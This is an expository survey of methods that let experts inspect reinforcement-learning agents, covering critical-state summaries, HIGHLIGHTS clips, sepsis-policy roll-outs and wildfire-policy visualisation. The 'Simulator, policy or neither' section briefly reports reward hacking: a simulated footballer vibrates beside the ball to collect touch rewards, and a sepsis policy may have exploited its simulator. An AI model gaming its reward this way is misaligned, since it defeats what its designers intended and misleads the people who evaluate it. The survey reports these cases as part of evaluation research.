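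In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observed that most of an agent's decisions hardly matter. A self-driving car can drift slightly left or right on an empty motorway without consequence, but it has to slow down at once if a car in front brakes hard. They called situations like the hard braking critical states and proposed showing people only those.

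To find them, they measured how much is at stake in the choice of action, according to the agent's own estimates. This is the state's criticality:

criticality = highest action value − average action value

The average is the return the agent would expect if it picked its next action at random, so criticality is the return it would expect to lose by doing so. Suppose a medical agent can choose between three treatments. For one patient, their action values are 10, 9.5 and 9. The average is 9.5 and the criticality is 0.5, so any of the treatments would do. For another patient, the values are 10, 2 and −30. The average is −6 and the criticality is 16, because a wrong choice could be disastrous. A state counts as critical if it scores above a threshold, which the researchers must set for each agent because the score is in units of reward.

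Huang and colleagues ran each of their driving agents for 10,000 steps and took the 10% of states with the highest criticality. Because the highest-scoring states often resemble one another, they sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each group.

A viewer can look for three kinds of fault in a set of states that the agent treats as critical. The agent may take the wrong action in a critical state. It may treat a harmless state as critical, such as having plenty of room behind another car. The set may also leave out a state that belongs in it, such as a red light.

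Huang and colleagues used the video game Pong to test how well 72 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk notice each fault. Some participants saw a hand-made set of critical states, with or without a planted fault, and others learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. A wrong action sharply lowered trust. A missing or needless state had no significant effect on ratings, although there was weak evidence that it made people readier to take over from the agent. People seem much better at noticing a visible mistake than an omission.

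In a second study, 60 Mechanical Turk workers judged two agents that steered a car along a motorway. One had trained for longer and crashed slightly less often, once per 700 steps against once per 640. It could also handle some simple traffic situations that the other could not. Participants saw both agents in critical states, in random states, or in a one-minute recording, then said how likely they would be to take control in various new situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the weaker agent than from the stronger one. They also gave the weaker agent lower trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

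Seeing critical states helped these participants tell the agents apart, but it also made them less inclined than the other two groups to take over from either agent, including the weaker one.

### From critical states to video clips

A single state can be hard to interpret without what came before and after it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore built summaries from short video clips. Their measure of a state's importance subtracts the lowest action value instead of the average:

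importance = highest action value − lowest action value

The two patients above would have importance scores of 1 and 40. An absurd option distorts importance more than it distorts criticality. If four treatments are worth 10 each and a fifth is worth −30, the four sensible choices are equally good, yet the importance is again 40, compared with a criticality of 8.

The algorithm works as follows, with the settings from Amir and Amir's experiments:

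1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games, always keeping the last 40 steps in memory.
2. At each step, calculate the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add this state. If it is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one in the summary, and drop that one.
4. Save a 40-step clip around the new state, including ten steps after it.
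5. Wait 50 steps before considering another state, so that clips do not overlap.
6. After the last game, show the five clips.

This can produce five clips of much the same event. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the third step once the summary is full. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. Suppose a full summary contains a narrow escape with an importance of 40 and a chance to eat a power pellet with an importance of 12, and a second narrow escape has an importance of 30. The basic algorithm would replace the pellet clip with the second escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes, finds the new one less important and leaves the summary unchanged. The variant needs a measure of similarity between states, which raises the same problem of scale as PolicyExplainer's search for the most similar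 patient.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on Mechanical Turk, with 40 people in one experiment and 48 in another. They trained three Ms. Pacman agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus if they chose the better player. In the first experiment, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early on. In the second experiment, when people compared the two agents that were hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with the more varied summaries as with basic HIGHLIGHTS.

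Participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary do not realise how much it leaves out.

Choosing the better of two players is also easier than finding a fault in one. Even comparisons can be difficult with HIGHLIGHTS, because it summarises each agent separately. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states HIGHLIGHTS selects, so their summaries look similar. This would matter to anyone comparing an agent before and after an update, as participants did in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025).

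### Dangers the agent has not learned

Criticality and importance both depend on the agent's own action values, which may be wrong. Suppose the true values for the second patient are 10, 2 and −30, but the agent has seen few such patients and estimates them at 10, 9.5 and 9. The criticality is then only 0.5, so the patient is left out of the selection. The agent is also more likely than usual to choose badly here, because its estimates for the treatments are almost equal. An expert who relies on this selection will tend to miss the cases where the agent most needs checking.

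Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining several agents' estimates. This would help only if the agents missed different states. Huang and colleagues hoped experts would notice what was missing, but the Pong study gives little reason to rely on that.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measured how far the agent's scores can be trusted. They defined a state's true criticality as the average drop in return if the agent's next few actions are random. To estimate it, they saved the game in that state, replayed it from there many times with different random actions, and compared the results with the agent's normal play. They then compared true criticality with HIGHLIGHTS-type scores, calculated from the agent's action values or, for agents without them, its action probabilities.

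The relationship was weak and noisy. One agent won nearly every point at Pong, yet its scores still seemed to understate the importance of some situations. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the last moment before a loss was among the top 5% of scores 47% of the time for one agent and 22% of the time for another. Chance would have given 5%, so the scores are informative. But an expert who reviewed only the top 5% would have missed more than half of the first agent's losses and more than three-quarters of the second's.

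Grushin and colleagues also convert the scores into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent could take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. At one setting, an agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole games and 2.5 just before it lost. Experts should find a number of tolerable mistakes easier to interpret than a difference between action values, though the researchers left testing this with users to future work. The method also needs a simulator that can return to any moment and try again. For patients, the only such simulators are learned from the same kind of records as the agent. True criticality also gives a low score to a state where the agent is already about to do the worst possible thing, because random actions would do no worse.

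Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) scored whole trajectories instead of single states in *Know your Trajectory*. They collected runs from throughout an agent's training on a simulated moon landing, so both good and bad attempts were included. When they ranked the runs by average importance, the top five all reached the 1,000-step time limit, which suggests that the agent was failing or wandering. They then multiplied each state's importance by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal. The new top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207, compared with an average reward of 117 for the first five.

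This produces a better set of highlights, but the measure of closeness also comes from the agent's own estimates. The method searches for the agent's best runs, and someone checking the agent for faults would want to see the others too. The experiments involved no human participants.

### Crashes and near-crashes

The alternative is to choose situations by what happened in them. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) presents a display for domain experts who have to approve a policy or identify its shortcomings before anyone uses it. The agent drives a car through a grid of streets with other traffic, ice, sand and broken road. The display takes recorded runs as input and does not use the agent's action values.

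A state counts as critical here if a crash will follow within a few steps unless the agent or another car changes speed or direction. The display marks each place where these states occurred with a disc of four rings on the street map. The centre stands for crashes, and the outer rings for states one, two and three steps from a crash. The colour of each ring shows how many of these states the runs contained at that spot. Users can filter the states by properties such as the agent's speed or the amount of traffic, then click on a disc to list the individual cases and open any run. The run appears as a path on the map, with the car's speed and acceleration at each step. The display also shows where ice or sand made the car move differently from how the agent had steered.

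Gros and colleagues tested this on 68 students, recruited through lectures and advertising in a computer science building. Half used the full display, while the other half could see the recorded runs but not the map of critical places, the highlighting or the details of each step.

In the first part, participants had 20 minutes to classify seven situations, deciding for instance whether an accident was avoidable or whether the agent had escaped one through luck. The group with the full display did better on all but one of the reported questions, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the second part, participants had 30 minutes to find an example of each class themselves and explain it. The group with the full display found about 15% more correct examples and explained 90% of those correctly, a 22% improvement on the other group. The groups differed significantly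 in both the number of correct examples and the number of correct explanations.

The second result is encouraging because finding and explaining a failure is close to what an expert has to do. However, the display had an advantage because it highlighted the critical states, and whether a state was critical was part of the answer. The study shows that people can find such states faster when a program marks them, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a fault the program had no definition for.

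The map also shows counts instead of rates, so a junction where the agent nearly crashed 50 times in 5,000 visits will look worse than a corner where it nearly crashed 10 times in 20. A rare failure may also be missing from a set of runs because it hasn't happened yet.

Medicine has no obvious equivalent of a near-crash, but a program could collect the cases in which an agent made a decision that Festor and colleagues classed as hazardous. *Trajectory Inspection* instead selected patient cases by how surprising they were.

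### Shortening the episodes

Viewers can also watch more episodes in the same time if each one is shorter. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) reduced a recording of a game to a short series of pictures. A neural network first compresses every frame into a list of numbers, so that similar frames get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups frames that are close in both appearance and time. The network turns the middle values of each group back into a picture, and these pictures in order form the abstracted trajectory. Viewers can read them from left to right on a slider, or on a map that places similar pictures near each other.

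In a pilot study, nine people who had a background in computer science but were not RL experts watched an animation of an agent playing a video game and had to find the matching trajectory among six. The six were either full or abstracted animations, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Most participants found the tool useful and preferred the slider to the map, which some thought cluttered.

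The study had nine participants, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that nothing important was lost. Participants could also match one recording to another without understanding why the agent acts as it does. Each picture is a reconstruction of a typical frame, so it may leave out a small detail that mattered. One participant remarked on the "mental leap" needed to fill in the missing frames. The researchers compared accuracy but not speed, so the study doesn't show whether the pictures save time, which would be their obvious benefit.

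Teams of agents are harder to summarise, because several things happen at once and each agent sees only its own surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises each episode in one diagram. Each task has one box, which lists all the robots that completed it. A program goes through each robot's tasks in order and draws an arrow from each task to the next. It then deletes any arrow between two tasks that a longer chain of arrows already connects. Where no chain connects two tasks, the diagram does not specify their order.

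For nine robots with seven tasks, the diagrams had eight boxes. An older method, which draws a separate flowchart for every robot, needed 534 boxes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the flowcharts covered 100 episodes and each diagram covered one. In this case, each of the 100 episodes also produced a different diagram, so someone would still have to choose which to show.

Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists, with an average age of 22.6, used both methods. For the three most frequent plans, they saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order, instead of the diagrams themselves. With these they answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly, compared with 3.1 with the flowcharts. Yet of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, only completeness was significantly higher, even though participants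 learned their scores before giving the ratings. Boggess and colleagues suggest that this may be because people are used to flowcharts.

Their second study, with 21 people from the same kind of mailing lists, tested written answers to questions such as "When do these robots do this task?". Here both accuracy and all seven ratings improved.

### Whether the selection gives a fair picture

Viewers may learn little about how an agent usually behaves from a set of dramatic moments. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. They trained one good agent and two with built-in faults. One faulty agent saw cars from too far away and became overcautious on the road. The other received such a large penalty for drowning that it never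 jumped onto a log.

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the answers of 77. Each saw six of 11 kinds of summary, most made of four five-second clips, and believed the players were human. They judged how far each player could get in the game and how much help it needed. The researchers compared these judgements with the agents' results over 2,000 games. In the table, 0 means that how participants compared the three players matched the results, and 1 means that their comparison was as wrong as possible.

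| Clips shown | Error about how far players get | Error about help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Favourable situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw clips of frequent situations accurately judged how far the players would get, but poorly judged how much help the players needed. Clips of rare situations had the opposite effect. People who saw two clips of each judged both well. Showing one clip of every kind gave variety but led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, perhaps because half of those clips showed rare or uncertain moments.

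None of the selections of clips revealed what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river, and viewers thought it needed practice everywhere. Clips of an agent's behaviour are badly suited to showing a fault like this one, which was something the agent never did.

Sequeira and Gervasio recommend adding figures for overall performance and a note on why each clip was included. Amir and Amir similarly want summaries to convey how likely each situation is, so that people do not give one striking event too much weight. A random sample of episodes would supply some of this information. For example, three failures in 20 random episodes give a reasonable first estimate of the agent's failure rate, 15%, which cannot be estimated from selected clips. A random sample also doesn't depend on the agent's estimates, so a patient whose danger the agent has not learned to recognise is as likely to appear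 as any other.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, however. If the agent fails in 5% of episodes, an expert who watches 20 at random has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no failure. Even after 20 clean episodes, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. In the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Amir and Amir, random material was also less useful than selected material for telling a better agent from a worse one.

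The two kinds of sample therefore suit different purposes, and an expert could reasonably ask for both, labelled separately. For medical records, the random sample should be drawn from patients rather than four-hour steps, because sampling steps would over-represent the patients who stayed longest.

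## Simulating what the agent expects to happen

An agent that plays Frogger leaves recordings for an expert to watch. The AI Clinician has treated nobody, so it has left none. It does come with a model of how patients respond to treatment, and researchers can run that model forward to see what the agent expects its advice to achieve. Each simulated course is called a roll-out, and producing one takes four steps:

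1. Choose a starting state, such as a real patient's condition at a certain hour.
2. Look up the action the policy takes in that state.
3. Draw the next state from the model's probabilities. If 70% of patients given this dose in this state moved to state B, the draw produces B 70% of the time.
4. Repeat until the model predicts an ending, such as survival or death, or the simulation reaches its maximum length.

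Because the third step involves chance, five roll-outs from the same start can all differ. A doctor can read each one like a hospital chart, with doses and blood pressure over time, and judge whether it could happen to a patient.

### Two sepsis patients and their simulated futures

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst, Kanjilal and Sontag rebuilt the AI Clinician from its designers' published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. They compared its roll-outs with what happened to the same patients in hospital. Reading thousands of charts this way is impractical, so they used two rules to pick cases likely to reveal a fault.

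The first rule is meant to find unusually aggressive advice. The researchers listed all 15 states in which doctors had chosen the agent's recommended action at most 1% of the time, and examined one in which the agent recommended much more treatment than doctors gave. The other rule is meant to find predictions of unusually good outcomes. The researchers ran five roll-outs from each patient's first recorded state and compared the average reward with the reward for the patient's real outcome. They then examined starting states where the gap was largest.

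The state chosen under the first rule appears 632 times in the training data. Patients in this state have mostly normal readings, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The most common treatment, given 161 times, was 30 cc of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. So little fluid probably served only to keep the drip open. The agent recommends 848 cc plus a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, a treatment doctors had given 6 times.

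All six of those patients survived, while 13 of the 161 (8%) who received the common treatment died, so the model learned that the aggressive treatment was better. But if the aggressive treatment's true death rate were also 8%, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶). Six survivors out of six are compatible even with a death rate of almost 40%. The AI Clinician excluded any action that doctors took fewer than five times in a state, and this action was included because they had taken it six times.

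One patient who had been in this state was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Doctors started fluids and a vasopressor about 8 hours into her stay, and scans at around 12 hours showed signs of fluid in her lungs. By 20 hours, doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. She later received drugs to remove fluid and went home in good condition on the fifth day after surgery.

In the roll-outs, which start at 20 hours, the policy restarts both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of more fluid in her lungs. In two of the five, she leaves intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most she leaves while still on the drug. Doctors would normally wean a patient off it and watch her for a while first. The simulated drug also seems to do very little. Her real blood pressure had risen within half an hour of an earlier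 dose, but in one roll-out her simulated pressure does not rise for about eight hours after a much larger dose. The display may explain some of this, because each simulated reading is the median for a group of patients, which could hide a change within the group.

The second rule identified a man who had collapsed. Scans showed fluid around his right lung and a large tumour, later diagnosed as stage IIIA lung cancer. Doctors drained the fluid, gave him antibiotics and a vasopressor, and began to reduce the vasopressor after 44 hours. Twelve days after the end of the record used for the simulation, he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards.

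All five roll-outs predicted that the patient would be alive after 90 days. Two ended after four hours and another after twelve, although an average intensive-care stay lasts 3.3 days. The policy would have restricted his fluids and vasopressor, which could hardly have saved him from the cancer. A doctor who reads the notes sees at once that the prediction does not account for the tumour. The notes also give reason to doubt the reward, because his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort, while the agent was rewarded for survival.

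The second rule will sometimes pick out a sound prediction, since a patient with a good outlook can still die. The notes are needed to tell whether the model was wrong or the patient was unlucky.

### Tracing the oddities to their causes

The researchers accepted that two patients could not prove anything wrong with the model, so they checked each oddity across the whole dataset.

To find out why stays ended so early, the researchers ran the doctors' own policy through the model. The model and that policy came from the same records, so the simulated stays should have been about as long as the real ones. But the real lengths formed a hump, while in the simulation short stays were the most common and longer ones were increasingly rare.

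The cause was a shortcut in preparing the data. The code cuts every record off after 20 four-hour steps, then adds an artificial final transition to "survived" or "died", depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Many patients were still in intensive care at that point, but the model treats them as having left. The model also doesn't track time, so it cannot learn that these endings happen only at step 20 and spreads them over earlier steps.

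In a simplified case where stays average 14 steps and have the same chance of ending at every step, about 20% of simulated patients leave within the first 12 hours. The average is still correct, so a check on averages can miss the fault. The AI Clinician's designers had compared average lengths in their 2019 reply, and *Trajectory Inspection* points out that the mismatch is much easier to see in the full distribution.

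*Sepsis World Model* (2019), a separate simulator built from intensive-care records, also produced very short stays when agents trained in it. Its developers suspected that they had overfitted the model that predicts when a stay ends. Simulators seem prone to ending stays at the wrong time, which doctors are well placed to notice.

The high vasopressor doses appeared to come from small samples. The researchers examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the agent's action. On average, each state contained 6.4 records of that action and 154.5 of the most common action. The most common action included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, yet the agent recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them and a large dose in 49. The 100 states account for 26.2% of the steps in the training data.

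These figures look much like what random choice would produce. Of the 25 possible dose pairs, 20 include a vasopressor and 10 include a large dose, so an agent that picked pairs at random would recommend a vasopressor in about 80 of the 100 states and a large dose in about 40. The AI Clinician's designers had cited its preference for vasopressors as evidence against a bias towards withholding treatment, but that preference may be mostly noise, at least in a quarter of the data. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their agent to commonly used treatments.

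Many roll-outs also ended with the patient discharged on vasopressors. Of the roll-outs that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient on the drug, compared with 4.9% of the 8,271 training records with the same ending. The four-hour steps and the cut-off may both contribute, but neither comes close to explaining so high a rate. The data record only the highest dose in each step, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step still counts as being on it. Among survivors whose records were cut off, only 10.3% ended on a vasopressor.

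The inspection led to specific repairs: handling the cut-off differently, keeping the agent closer to treatments with enough records, and adding information such as recent surgery or cancer to the state.

The paper provides little evidence about how doctors judge the roll-outs. It reports no panel of clinicians, though one of its four researchers, Kanjilal, is a physician. The clinical reviews it describes cover two patients, both chosen because something looked wrong. Nobody measured how many faults other doctors would find in the same roll-outs, or how often they would object to a sound prediction.

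### Whether to fight a forest fire

When lightning starts a fire in a US National Forest, the manager has to decide whether to suppress it or let it burn. For most of the twentieth century the policy was to put out every fire as fast as possible. The government officially dropped that policy in 1978. *Allowing a wildfire to burn* (Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues, 2013) describes how the policy let dead wood and dense growth build up in forests that used to have frequent small fires, so fires there now tend to be larger and more severe.

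Letting a fire burn can clear some of this fuel and make later fires cheaper to fight, but it can also destroy timber and houses or kill people. The benefits may take decades to appear, so no manager can learn the best policy from experience alone.

Houtman and colleagues built a simulator for about 72,000 hectares of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon. It draws lightning strikes and weather from historical records, spreads each fire across the map, then updates the trees and fuel. For each of 500 possible fires, they simulated 50 futures over 100 years, with and without suppression of that first fire. In some conditions, letting the first fire burn saved a lot of money on fighting later ones. But they assumed that crews would fight every later fire, so the study compared single decisions rather than policies.

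In *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues developed MDPvis, a display for examining whole policies. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a problem with states, actions and rewards. The intended users include forest managers who do not program but are willing to spend time learning this way of describing a problem.

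The top of the screen has settings for the reward, the simulator and the policy. A user might raise the value of timber or make the policy more likely to fight fires in dry weather. One button trains a new policy for the changed settings, and another produces a new set of roll-outs.

The results appear below as fan charts. For each year, the software sorts the simulated futures by some quantity, such as the area burned, and draws ten bands from the lowest value to the highest, each covering a tenth of the futures. The bands get darker towards the median. A wide fan means the futures differ greatly. The dark median line need not resemble any single future, because a different future may be the median each year.

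Users can select part of a chart, such as the years with the largest fires, and all the other charts then show only the futures that pass through it. Once few enough futures remain, they are drawn as separate lines instead of a fan. Clicking a line shows maps of the timber and fuel in that future, in a form the foresters already used. A comparison mode subtracts one set of futures from another.

Experts can learn more from such charts if they decide beforehand what the charts should look like. Suppose a forester compares a policy that lets every fire burn with one that fights them all. Under the first, more land should burn at the start and less later, as the fuel runs down. If the extra burned area keeps growing, something is probably wrong. Experts can also test extreme settings. If they raise the value of timber to billions of dollars and train a new policy, it should start fighting fires.

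### What the foresters found

McGregor et al. described the first session in which their forestry colleagues used the display, working with the doctoral student who had built it. The session exposed faults in several parts of the system.

Some of the errors were in the simulator. When the foresters selected the largest fires and opened the maps, they saw that fire was not spreading east or south from where it started. This had been hard to see in smaller fires because rectangular patches of felled timber obscured their outlines. The foresters also noticed that the weather differed slightly between two policies, even though fighting a fire cannot change the weather. The program was using its random numbers in a different order depending on the action, so a manager comparing two policies would also have been comparing different weather, and after trying enough policies could have chosen one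 because its weather was favourable.

Another fault was in the training. The foresters could easily beat the computer's best policies by changing the settings by hand, probably because of a division by zero in the program that searched for better policies.

The most surprising result was that letting every fire burn earned more than fighting them all. McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues had described the session earlier in *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*, where they could not say whether the simulator or current forestry practice was wrong. They had also noticed that timber harvests hardly changed between policies, but left that unexplained.

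The later paper's explanation is that the simulator limits the harvest according to how fast the trees are growing. Trees grow very quickly after a large fire, so such a fire can raise the limit. Apart from that, the harvest depended little on the policy, so fighting fires cost money without bringing in more timber. After trying other simulators of federal land, the researchers concluded that the result reflected real trade-offs there. The apparent bug was probably a consequence of how harvests are set in federal forests. This left the team with a different problem, because a policy of always letting fires burn is not interesting to study.

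The foresters co-authored the papers and had formulated the problem themselves, so they were unusually well prepared to spot mistakes. McGregor and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. They did not count how many faults the foresters would have found with ordinary tools, and they did not test the display on forest managers outside the project.

The display also exposed a fault in someone else's software. McGregor and colleagues loaded a standard practice problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They had set its controls to be unreliable, so the car's path should have varied between runs, but the fan chart had no width because a spelling mismatch had left the setting without effect. An animation of a single run would not have revealed the fault, since it would have looked normal.

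### A reward for each group

People disagree about fires partly because they want different things from a forest. In the 1990s, disputes over forest management in the Pacific Northwest occasionally turned violent. In *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (2017), McGregor, Houtman and colleagues wanted to let the groups in such disputes enter their own priorities and see which policy would serve them best.

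They built rewards from five components. Two, the cost of fighting fires and the value of timber, are measured in money. The air quality component subtracts points for every day of smoke. The ecological component penalises differences from the official restoration target, and the recreation component penalises differences from the forest that hikers and campers prefer, which has old, widely spaced pines. They then combined these components to represent four constituencies and searched for the best policy for each.

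| Constituency | Reward | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Home owners | Clean air and recreation | Fight about 80% of fires |
| Timber companies | Timber, minus the cost of fighting fires | Let most fires burn |
| Politics | The view of a decision maker who does not pay for firefighting | Let most fires burn |
| Composite | All components, added without weights | Let most fires burn |

The home owners' policy is a compromise because smoke gives them a reason to fight every fire, but occasional light fires clear the undergrowth and leave the old pines standing. The timber and political policies are similar for different reasons, because the timber group gets larger harvests and the political group gets a forest closer to its ecological target. Someone who saw only the two policies could easily miss that the groups wanted different things.

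Each policy is a decision tree with four levels of tests. The first level tests whether rain or snow is likely to end the fire within eight days, a limit the researchers set after discussions with land managers. The next three test how much of the landscape has built up high levels of fuel, how dry and intense the burning conditions are, and how close the date is to the start or end of the fire season. The order of the tests is fixed, and the search adjusts only the 14 thresholds below the first level. The tree is the policy itself, so fidelity is not a concern, but the search cannot find policies that need a different kind of test.

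McGregor and colleagues judged that the results made sense for each interest group, but they had written the rewards themselves to approximate what each group wants. No home owners or timber companies took part, so the experiment could not test whether those groups would recognise their interests in the rewards, or agree more readily after seeing the consequences.

### Making the simulation fast enough

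A single 100-year run of the full simulator can take 7 hours, which is too slow for exploring policies interactively. Thirty runs, enough for a rough fan chart, could take one computer almost nine days.

McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*, got round the slow simulator by reusing old runs. They ran it once for each of 360 policies and stored the result of every fire under both the action the policy chose and the one it did not. To simulate a new policy, their program searches the store for the most similar landscape in the same year. It takes the weather and lightning strike stored with that landscape, looks up what the new policy would do about the fire, and copies the stored result of that action. It then repeats the search from the resulting landscape until it has simulated a century. The program uses each stored result only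 once per set of futures.

The search compares landscapes on seven features, such as tree height and amount of fuel. It ignores weather and the location of lightning because no policy can influence them. Leaving them out makes a good match much easier to find.

The researchers tested the method by measuring the distance between the median lines in its fan charts and those from the slow simulator, relative to the height of the chart. They repeated this for 20 quantities, including burned area and timber harvest. Even a small store gave accurate medians for policies like those used to build it. For a policy that fought fires only in the northern half of the map, the error was high at first but fell quickly as the store grew. The error did not fall with an older version of the method, which included weather in the search.

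The test shows that the fast method's medians are accurate, but not how well it reproduces the largest fires, at the far edge of the fan. The foresters had used those fires to discover that fire was not spreading properly. The method also compares summaries of a landscape without tracking exactly where the fuel lies, and it copies any mistake in the slow simulator. It is better suited to comparing broad policies than to deciding whether an individual fire looks right.

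Because the estimates were fast, a search program could try many sets of thresholds for each constituency. McGregor and colleagues then ran the best policy for each constituency at least 50 times on the slow simulator. The fast estimates were consistently too high, as expected, because a search that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is high partly by luck. They still fell within the middle half of the slow simulator's results. Only the home owners' policy was clearly better than the alternatives, which included always fighting fires and never fighting them. For the other three constituencies, 50 runs were not enough to show which policy was best, so a user should not give much weight to small differences between policies.

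### Simulator, policy or neither

An expert who sees an implausible future in a roll-out cannot tell from the roll-out alone what caused it. In the Oregon wildfire example, fires never went east because of a flaw in the simulator, and the poor policies came from a flaw in the search. The success of letting every fire burn may not have been an error.

Running a familiar policy through the same simulator helps separate these cases. *Trajectory Inspection* did this with the doctors' policy, and the short stays remained, so the fault was in the model. The list of tests for MDPvis also includes checking whether the historical policy reproduces historical results. If the oddity disappears under the familiar policy, the new one becomes the more likely cause, but the simulator may still be wrong in situations that the familiar policy never reaches.

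Sometimes the division is unclear because the agent has learned to exploit a mistake in the simulator. McGregor and colleagues retell the example of a simulated footballer that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The fault could lie with the reward or with the simulator, which allowed such movement. The AI Clinician's policy could have exploited its model in a similar way, because the model linked vasopressors with early discharge and survival, and the policy was trained to seek survival. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of patient simulators, warns that a faulty simulator can amplify bias in this way. It says that any policy learned in a simulator should pass checks for clinical plausibility and be shown to work on new patients.

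An implausible roll-out is stronger evidence that a model is wrong than a plausible one is that the model is right. Doctors often find simulated patients realistic. In *Organ-Agents* (2025), 15 critical-care physicians each reviewed 30 simulated courses, and average realism ratings were about 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5. In *InterGenEHR+* (2026), four clinicians gave simulated patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood an average plausibility rating of 4.10. In both studies, the clinicians rated the simulator, not a treatment policy. A simulated course can look like a real patient's and still be wrong about what a different dose would have done. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy whose value was overestimated when it was evaluated inside a model, even though the agent had full access to the patient's state during training.

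These weaknesses matter more when the agent relies on the simulator to choose a treatment. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) presents a sepsis agent that can try out a dose in a learned simulator before recommending it. The simulator, trained on about 70% of 20,092 intensive-care stays, returns the average predicted state four hours later. A doctor shown only that average would not know whether similar patients had all responded similarly or some had recovered while others got worse.

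## Performance measures an expert can read

The return can omit or hide things an expert cares about, so the expert also needs the separate measures that people in the job already use, such as deaths, costs, breaches of safety rules and worst cases. The right measures depend on the work. Air traffic controllers, for instance, may judge safety by more than the distance between aircraft.

### Two policies with the same return

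Suppose an agent earns 100 points for each patient who survives, loses 100 for each who dies, and loses 10 for each hazardous decision. The table compares two invented policies over 1,000 patients each, without discounting.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 110 |
| Hazardous decisions | 200 | 0 |
| Patients affected by hazardous decisions | 20 | 0 |
| Average return | 78 | 78 |

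The returns are equal because 200 hazardous decisions lower the return by as much as ten extra deaths. Whoever set the penalty decided that 20 hazardous decisions were as bad as one death. A doctor might disagree, but could not tell from the number 78 that anyone had made this choice.

The third row matters too, because Policy A's average of 0.2 hazardous decisions per patient would meet a limit of 0.25 even though 20 patients receive an average of ten each. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that limits on averages may be too weak when a rare violation is severe. Zhao also argues that designers should not express strict clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because an agent can offset a penalty by earning points elsewhere. The sepsis agent that Festor and colleagues retrained with such a penalty still made thousands of hazardous recommendations.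 If doctors consider an action unacceptable whatever the benefit, blocking it is safer than penalising it.

Familiar quantities can also mislead when shown alone. A shorter average stay can come from good care or from a policy that discharges patients too early, so the expert needs to see length of stay next to deaths.

Experts also need to see performance in units they know. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained agents to choose drugs that prevent blood clots, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. With one reward, the agent appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a highly statistically significant difference. A neurologist can't interpret that figure, but can interpret its equivalent on the 0-to-6 scale that doctors use to rate disability after a stroke. On that scale the difference is about 0.06 points, while the smallest difference that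 matters clinically is about 1 point.

Separate measures can also help locate a fault. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets designers try out an interface on a simulated person with simulated muscles before they test it on real people. Earlier tools reported little more than average reward and episode length. An overall success rate of 80% across five targets could mean that the simulated person misses each target 20% of the time, or that they always hit four and never reach the fifth. The tool's dashboard shows the success rate for each target and the parts of the reward during training. It also produces videos, because jerky or unnatural movement may not show up in the numbers.

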